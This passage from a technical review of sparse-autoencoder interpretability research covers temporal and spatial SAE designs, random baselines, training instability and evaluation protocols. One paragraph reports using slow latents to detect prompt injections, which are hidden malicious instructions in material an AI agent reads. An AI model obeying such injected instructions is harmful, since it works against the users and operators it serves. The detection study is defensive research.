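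In the same study, Temporal Feature Analysis did worse than Lubana and colleagues had reported. It explained 62 percent of the variance on Gemma with 16,384 latents and the same amount of training data as the other designs, even though its attention layer added about 1.07 billion parameters. A model of that size may need more training, so the comparison favours the smaller designs.

The slowest 1 percent of the latents tracked the subject of a text well. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained classifiers to identify the current subject from a limited number of latents. Choosing the slowest latents worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels. The fast latents had clearer individual meanings, such as a phrase in patent citations or a command in a programming language.

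The researchers also tested whether slow latents could help detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They ran Gemma 2 2B on records of agents' work, trained a classifier on the latent codes at the end of the suspicious passage, and then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs did best at the passage itself but fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow latents kept more of the signal.

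Memory alone can't explain that result for latents like the cosmology one. After 350 tokens, a latent with a λⱼ of 0.918 keeps less than a trillionth of its original state. The encoder must have turned such latents on again, so the later activations still contained some sign of the injection. Luo and colleagues also suspect that renewed activity contributes.

### Spatial-SAE

Image patches have neighbours in two dimensions. Mencattini and colleagues first checked whether position matters in DINOv2's activations. A patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. Since both groups come from one image, shared content can't account for the difference.

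Their model of the data splits each patch's code into two parts, zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth part sᵢ contains what the patch shares with its neighbours, such as a stretch of grass. The local part rᵢ contains what is specific to the patch, such as an edge or a small object. Both parts are sparse, and the MAP reading adds two terms to the usual loss, each multiplied by a weight:

- for the smooth part, the sum of ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² over neighbouring patches
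- for the local part, κ times the sum of ‖rᵢ‖² over all patches, minus the sum of ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² over neighbouring patches

The constant κ depends on the grid and keeps the second term from becoming negative.

For one latent across a row of four patches, the activation patterns 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 have the same L1 penalty. If the latent belongs to the smooth part, the first pattern adds 1 to the loss and the second adds 3, so the loss favours a connected region. If it belongs to the local part, with κ at 3.41 for this row, the first adds 5.83 and the second adds 3.83, so the loss favours scattered activity. Rearranging the patches can therefore change the loss even when the L1 penalty stays the same.

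Mencattini and colleagues derive Spatial-SAE from this model. It estimates the two parts in turn. For each patch, attention combines the activations of the neighbours, but not of the patch itself, into a smooth code. The SAE subtracts this code's reconstruction from the patch's activation, and a second encoder turns the remainder into the local code. Each part has its own section of the dictionary. The design resembles Temporal Feature Analysis, except that the patch does not influence its own prediction.

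### Recovery on artificial images and DINOv2

To test recovery of known concepts, Mencattini and colleagues generated activations on a 16-by-16 grid, where some concepts covered smooth regions and others formed small spots. They varied the smoothness and local structure across 300 settings and compared Spatial-SAE with an ordinary SAE for each of four encoders. Averaged over the encoders, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in 288 of the 300 settings. The table shows how often it had the better score.

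| Encoder | Match with true directions | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Spatial-SAE always reconstructed the activations less well, except with JumpReLU. The researchers expected this kind of loss, having argued in earlier work that the dictionary with the best reconstruction may mix concepts.

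The researchers built the data from smooth and local concepts, so the test suits their design, although they didn't draw the data from their own prior. They also trained the same two-part SAE without the neighbour terms. Adding the terms raised F1 across the settings, by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the benefit doesn't come only from having two parts.

On DINOv2, they used photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. For each class, they found the latent with the best F1 and expressed its score as a percentage of a linear classifier's. With TopK, the average rose from 57.5 percent for the ordinary SAE to 65.4 percent for Spatial-SAE. They also measured how much more alike codes are within an outlined region than across its border, at equal distances. This rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the latents without knowing which SAE had produced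 each one, and it gave the Spatial-SAE latents better ratings for all four encoders.

The loss in reconstruction was greatest for fine detail. The ordinary SAE's R² was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the picture and by 0.37 for those that change fastest. Mencattini and colleagues think this fine-detail part of the activation contains few concepts. They can't confirm this with their labels, which mostly outline whole objects and surfaces. A network might also represent edges, whiskers or printed letters, and an SAE that misses these would score no worse on this test.

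### Activations already carry context

By the middle of a language model, attention has already moved information from earlier tokens into each activation. Image models do the same with patches, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge. An SAE that encodes each activation separately can therefore still detect a topic. If its topic latent keeps turning on and off, the network may represent the topic only at some tokens, and a smoother latent could result from the added loss.

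Consistent with this objection, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for abstract concepts in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions instead of changing smoothly. Its method avoids this by averaging activations over a whole passage before training the SAE.

Smoothness scores can't settle whether a network's concepts persist across tokens, because the temporal designs produce smoothness directly. Luo and colleagues measured the largest jump in each latent between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Gemma, the states of their slow latents scored 0.03, compared with 0.14 or 0.15 for ordinary SAEs. But before blending with earlier values, the encoder outputs for the same latents scored 0.26, which is less smooth than ordinary latents, so the averaging accounted for all of the extra smoothness.

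The same distinction affects how well slow latents separate subjects. In one text made of passages on four subjects, the cosine similarity between two tokens' states was 0.57 higher when the tokens came from the same passage than from different passages. For the encoder outputs, it was only 0.03 higher. Averaging weak signals can reveal a real topic, so the larger difference can still be meaningful, but the state at one token describes the recent text as well as that token's activation.

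Temporal SAEs are less open to this criticism. After training, their encoder processes each activation separately, so whatever a stable latent detects must be present in every activation where it fires. The contrastive loss can therefore only select directions that already stay constant through a text. It's less clear that it does so reliably. Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level latents on Pythia were smoother than the low-level ones, scoring 0.09 against 0.17 (lower is smoother). When Luo and colleagues trained a Temporal SAE on the same model, the high-level latents were less smooth, scoring 0.18 against 0.11.

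Ordinary SAEs, which have no temporal loss, provide stronger evidence that concepts persist in the network. Luo and colleagues took the tokens where a latent was on and measured how much of its direction remained in later activations, relative to the average. They compared normal documents with documents made of sentences from different sources. This amount fell with distance τ roughly as τ^−0.32 in the normal documents and τ^−0.9 in the mixed ones. At these rates, the amount at 100 tokens is 23 percent of the amount at one token in a normal document, but less than 2 percent in a mixed one. The activations thus keep some of a concept's direction while a document stays on the same subject.

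However, an ordinary SAE seems to lose little of this in reconstruction. Luo and colleagues added the previous token's code to the current reconstruction, with a separate learned weight for each latent. This reduced the remaining error by 0.6 to 0.9 percent on Pythia and by about 0.4 percent on Gemma, while codes from unrelated text didn't help. Each latent could contribute only along its own atom, so a more flexible correction might recover more. The result suggests that the current activation already provides nearly everything the SAE needs to reconstruct it. Information from neighbours would then matter mainly for choosing between codes that reconstruct about equally well.

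Researchers could test that choice where the two kinds of SAE disagree. Suppose a persistent cooking latent is on at tokens where the ordinary SAE's cooking latent is off. They could remove the cooking direction from the network's activations at those tokens and check whether the network gets worse at predicting later words about cooking. If it does, the concept was present and the ordinary SAE missed it. If nothing changes, the concept was probably absent at those tokens and the smoothing added it. The same test would work for images when a persistent latent covers a whole dog and an ordinary SAE's latent covers only parts of it.

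## Telling a wrong assumption from a poor fit

When a cooking latent turns off in the middle of a recipe, the network may have stopped representing the concept at that token, the encoder may have failed to detect it, or training may never have found the right dictionary atom. An SAE returns a dictionary in all of these cases, and would do so even if the network didn't store concepts as sums of directions. Researchers therefore need controls that separate a wrong assumption about the network from a weak encoder, a bad training run or an uninformative benchmark.

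### Replacing the encoder

The encoder is the easiest part to test separately. Researchers can train an SAE, keep its atoms fixed, and search for the best code for each activation, as in sparse coding. The decoder hasn't changed, so any improvement must come from replacing the encoder.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder always leaves some room for improvement. Their theorem covers activations that are sums of up to K concept directions, where K is at least 2 and there are more concepts than dimensions. The proof supposes that some encoder returns the right amounts for every such sum, and derives a contradiction:

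1. When a concept occurs alone, its own pre-activation must equal its amount, and all the others must be zero or negative.
2. Pre-activations add when activations add. If concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the first pre-activation is the amount of concept 1 plus whatever concept 2 contributes. It must still equal the amount of concept 1, so the contribution is exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each concept affects only its own pre-activation. With N concepts, this takes N independent dimensions, but the activation has fewer.

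The theorem is a worst-case result about perfectly recovering every possible code. Other researchers have shown that a one-layer encoder can succeed on most random codes if its weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem therefore shows that the amortisation gap exists, but not that it is large.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional activations from 16 concepts, three present at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. They scored each method by how well its codes correlated with the true amounts of each concept. An encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE's, and a search that started from the SAE's codes scored highest.

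On a real network, the same replacement can turn out in three ways:

| Effect of the search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Latents match known concepts better | The dictionary contained the concepts, but the encoder missed them |
| Only reconstruction improves | The search uses its freedom to fit interference or noise |
| Neither improves | The dictionary lacks the right atoms |

In the five-atom example, the encoder returned 2 for a concept whose true amount was 3. A search would have found 3, so the error came from the encoder. In the absorption example, the child's atom was (0.71, 0.71), and a search, like the SAE, reconstructs (1, 1) with that atom alone and leaves the parent's latent off. The dictionary is wrong there even though both concepts are directions, so a failed search doesn't refute the additive assumption. A further test is to replace the learned atoms with directions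 estimated from labelled examples. If the search then turns on the right latents, the assumption was fine and training was the problem.

Atoms also adapt to the encoder they train with, so a fixed dictionary may understate what a better encoder could do. When O'Neill and colleagues made each method learn its own dictionary on the artificial data, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10 percent on both codes and atoms. They also trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 Small. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent was active. The median F1 of these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding.

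O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable latents don't require a simple encoder. But their sparse coding was poorly tuned at this scale, so its score is weak evidence. A good description of a latent also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, as Bricken and colleagues worried about strong solvers. There is some reason to share that worry, because matching pursuit reconstructed Gemma's activations best but detected known concepts worst.

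### Comparing with chance

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when part of it is random. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random atoms, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, each atom could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

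| Version | R² | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show how accurately a classifier detects known concepts from the best one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. Language models could also predict latents' activity from short descriptions about as well when the atoms were near their random start (0.88) as when they were trained (0.90).

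Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs had a significantly higher R² in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. But when probing used only one latent, the random encoder achieved more than 60 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. For almost any concept, a few of the 73,728 random directions will correlate with it, and the test picks the best one. A 0.02 improvement in probing from a new design is therefore small compared with what random weights already provide.

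The version with atoms near their random start can still learn a lot. Its encoder is unconstrained, and probing uses only the encoder. Its atoms can also move somewhat. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly every concept's direction is close to perpendicular. So the good scores show mainly that these tests don't require accurate atoms. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

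A related control randomises the network under study. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often roughly match SAEs trained on the real models, both in how well they reconstruct activations and in how interpretable their latents are. A random network has learned no concepts, so the interpretable latents of an SAE trained on it presumably reflect patterns in the text itself.

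Artificial data allow a stricter comparison because the true directions are known. In a simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, all concepts were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did almost as badly, although each of these three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance. All four designs have the same kind of decoder and therefore make the same additive assumption. Someone who had tried only BatchTopK could easily have concluded, wrongly, that this assumption was false.

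The task was hard because the activations had 100 dimensions and the compressed-sensing threshold, K log(N/K), is also about 100, up to a constant factor. TopK's success shows it was still possible. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active latents reduces the number of wrong solutions that training can reach. TopK didn't have the same advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions also came close to the trained one.

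Even when the true directions are known, different teams can rank SAE designs differently. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's atoms matched the true directions best and Matryoshka's worst, with average cosines of 0.64 and 0.31 at an L0 of 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the directions best. Differences in training settings seem the most likely reason.

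### Repeating the training

If a network has one true dictionary and SAEs reliably find it, two training runs should produce the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

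TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, while SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses many latents that a researcher would find meaningful.

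Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of what the network uses. The disagreement they found between SAEs is strong evidence that the list is incomplete. It is much weaker evidence against the LRH, because TopK SAEs also disagreed on Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, where every concept was a direction.

Some of the disagreement on Pythia also seems to come from unfinished training. Longer training increased the overlap between runs. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine runs, and the rarest in only one. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

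In other cases several dictionaries are equally good, and no amount of training would make the runs agree. Rotating the eight atoms around a circle is one example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that, without further assumptions, reconstruction can't reliably separate concepts that always occur together. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), are always both present, and vary independently in amount between 1 and 2, so the activations fill a square. Two latents can rebuild every point in it using the correct atoms, atoms along (2, 1) and (1, 2), or any pair in between. An L1 penalty is even lower for the wrong atoms, because they lie closer to the data and need smaller amounts. Inputs with only one of the concepts would rule out the wrong atoms.

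Instability counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts a single best dictionary and the training method can find it. Researchers can check the second condition by running the same method on artificial data of similar size and sparsity. They can also compare the losses of two SAEs trained on the same activations. If one has a clearly lower loss, the other probably trained badly. If the losses are equal but the atoms differ, the dictionaries may be alternative descriptions of those activations.

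### Small changes to the input

An SAE can also be unstable without any retraining. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested how the set of active latents changes when a phrase gains an adjective. If activations are sums of concepts, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The researchers wrote 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before the noun, and looked only at the latents active on the noun.

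Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents that were active for the bare noun turned off. This share grew with each added adjective and was often larger in deeper layers. On artificial activations built from 70 known concepts, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the old latents when a second concept was added to the first, so SAEs can pass this test when the additive assumption holds.

Bolik and colleagues looked into several explanations. Absorption could produce the effect, but Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. Interference between overlapping atoms didn't seem to explain losses this large. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. About 80 percent of these had pre-activations near zero at the noun, so the activation had mostly stopped pointing in their direction but did not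 point strongly against it.

This doesn't yet show that the network fails to add concepts. Putting "yellow" before "shovel" also changes the word just before the noun, so a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should turn off. A better test would be to train a linear classifier to detect, say, tools in labelled activations. If the classifier still detects the shovel when the SAE's tool latent is off, the SAE has missed a concept that is present.

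The encoder alone can also cause this failure. Bolik and colleagues note that TopK SAEs can't pass the test because each newly active latent must displace another.

### Why reconstruction can't decide

When L0 is too low, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, wrong atoms can reconstruct better than correct ones. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, trace this to how often concepts occur together. They describe an SAE by three numbers:

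- Rate is the average L0.
- Distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error.
- Polysemanticity measures how far atoms mix concepts. For each atom, take 1 minus its highest squared cosine with any true concept direction, then average over atoms. An atom that follows one concept scores 0, and an atom halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

If we require lower polysemanticity, the best achievable error at a given L0 can only rise or stay the same, because any extra requirement removes some of the candidate autoencoders. How much the error rises depends on which concepts occur together.

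Suppose an SAE has two latents for three perpendicular concepts, each of which is either absent or present with size 1. B and C occur independently, each in half of the inputs. A occurs only with B, in 70 percent of the inputs that contain B. If each atom must represent one concept, the best choice is B and C. The SAE then misses A in 35 percent of all inputs, for an error of 0.35. Replacing B's atom with the sum of A and B leaves mistakes only on inputs that contain B without A, so the error falls to 0.15, while L0 stays at 1.

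In this setting, mixing A into B's atom helps whenever B occurs more often with A than without it. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition depends on raw co-occurrence, not correlation. Two independent concepts that are each present 60 percent of the time satisfy it, although their correlation is zero. The calculation allows only atoms that are sums of whole concepts. If an atom can include any amount of A, mixing may help even when B usually occurs without A.

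The example depends on having too few latents. With three latents and an L0 of 1.35, the correct atoms would have no error. The trade-off therefore matters for SAEs that are too narrow or too sparse, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimates suggest that many public SAEs are too sparse. For such SAEs, a design that reconstructs better at the same L0 may simply be better at mixing concepts. Comparing description lengths has the same weakness, since naming one mixed atom takes fewer bits than naming two correct ones.

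Mencattini and colleagues also use the trade-off to judge the metrics in SAEBench. They take pairs of SAEs in which one has both a lower L0 and a lower error, and expect a good metric to rate that SAE as at least as polysemantic as the other. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, the language-model interpretability score failed this test in 89 percent of pairs. Sparse probing, the best metric, failed in 35 percent, and random scores would fail in half.

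That audit is less damaging than it looks. The theorem concerns the best possible SAE under each set of limits, but the audit uses ordinary trained SAEs. An SAE with both more active latents and a higher error may have trained badly and may also have worse latents, in which case even a perfectly accurate metric would break the rule.

### When recovery is provable

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that training finds the right atoms under some conditions. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most s concept directions, each with a non-negative weight. There may be more concepts than dimensions, as long as the number of concepts grows no faster than a power of the number of dimensions. Several sets of directions can usually explain the same activations, so they add conditions that make the concepts identifiable.

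They then prove that a method called bias adaptation recovers all the concepts when data follow this model and meet further conditions. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training, rather than relying on a penalty, so that the latent activates on some inputs, but rarely. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a practical variant learned more consistent atoms across runs than TopK did and reconstructed activations about as well at the same sparsity.

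If a method is proven to find sparse sums of directions but still returns different atoms on every run, poor training becomes a less likely explanation. But the data can violate the proof's other conditions even when the additive assumption holds. For instance, some concepts may always occur together, or may have negative amounts. Chen and colleagues exclude negative amounts because they expect the opposite of a concept's direction to mean something quite different. Their proof is also for a simpler algorithm than the one they ran on Qwen.

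### Concepts that people have labelled

Human labels provide evidence that doesn't come from the SAE's own loss. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents with labelled attributes of images, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Because one attribute may be spread over several latents, they build a small group for each attribute:

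1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute, giving precision at least as much weight as recall.
2. Set aside the images where that latent is on, and choose the latent that best matches the rest.
3. Continue until another latent no longer raises the F1 score of the group, which counts as on if any of its latents is on.

They run the same procedure on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

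A match could still come from something that tends to accompany the attribute, such as a typical background. Klotz and colleagues therefore created pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as whether a belly is solid or striped. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the latents matched to stripes should turn on and those matched to a solid belly should turn off. On SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these edits, so they recommend moderate sizes. Of the metrics they examined, only theirs reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

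The scoring rule counts a group as on when any member is on, which assumes that a concept's latents each cover different cases. If the SAE instead represents a striped belly with one latent for stripes and one for bellies, the group would also count as on for a striped wing. The procedure also ignores how strongly a latent is active, which disadvantages designs that use that strength to encode a value. And the network may not represent the attributes that people chose to label, in which case a low score doesn't indicate a flaw in the SAE.

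Editing an image shows what a latent detects. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information, which requires changing the network's activations directly.

### Data built from the hypothesis

Many of the reported successes come from artificial data that share the assumptions of the design being tested. In Nelson and colleagues' comparison, AbsTopK reconstructed much better than TopK on data made of two-sided concepts, but slightly worse on real activations. Matching pursuit did well on a small artificial tree but poorly on SynthSAEBench.

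Spatial-SAE's better results on artificial images have the same limitation. Mencattini and colleagues' test on DINOv2 is better evidence because nobody chose how that network arranges its activations. However, the test's labels outline whole objects, which favours latents that cover connected regions.

Artificial data are more useful for finding faults. If a design fails on data made to suit it, the problem is in its encoder or its training, but success shows only that the design works as intended. Researchers can learn more by generating datasets from several hypotheses and training every design on each one. This can reveal false alarms, such as the three-atom blocks in which Jerpelea and Ananthram found unrelated one-dimensional concepts.

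### A short protocol

Suppose a ReLU SAE has no clean latent for some concept, and a researcher suspects that no flat boundary can isolate it. These steps would test the suspicion:

1. State the failure that the assumption predicts, and what would rule it out. If no flat boundary isolates the concept, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations must fail too. If the classifier succeeds, the encoder could have isolated the concept and training didn't find the boundary.
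2. Train the same SAE on artificial data from rival hypotheses. Rare concepts, concepts that often occur together and an L0 that is too low can all produce poor latents even when flat boundaries would work. If the failure looks the same in those cases, it can't identify the cause.
3. Compare the SAE with an alternative design at the same L0 and with the same number of parameters. Equal width isn't enough, because an AbsTopK latent covers two directions and a block covers several. Both designs also need the same amount of training, several random seeds and a version with random weights.
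4. Intervene on the network. Change its activations in the way the hypothesis recommends, make the change that a rival hypothesis recommends, and see which one has the predicted effect on the output.

The last step can be decisive, as Csordás and colleagues' experiment on small recurrent networks shows. In the smallest networks, the onion edit usually worked and the linear edits almost never did. The experiment didn't use an SAE, so no encoder or dictionary could have caused the difference.
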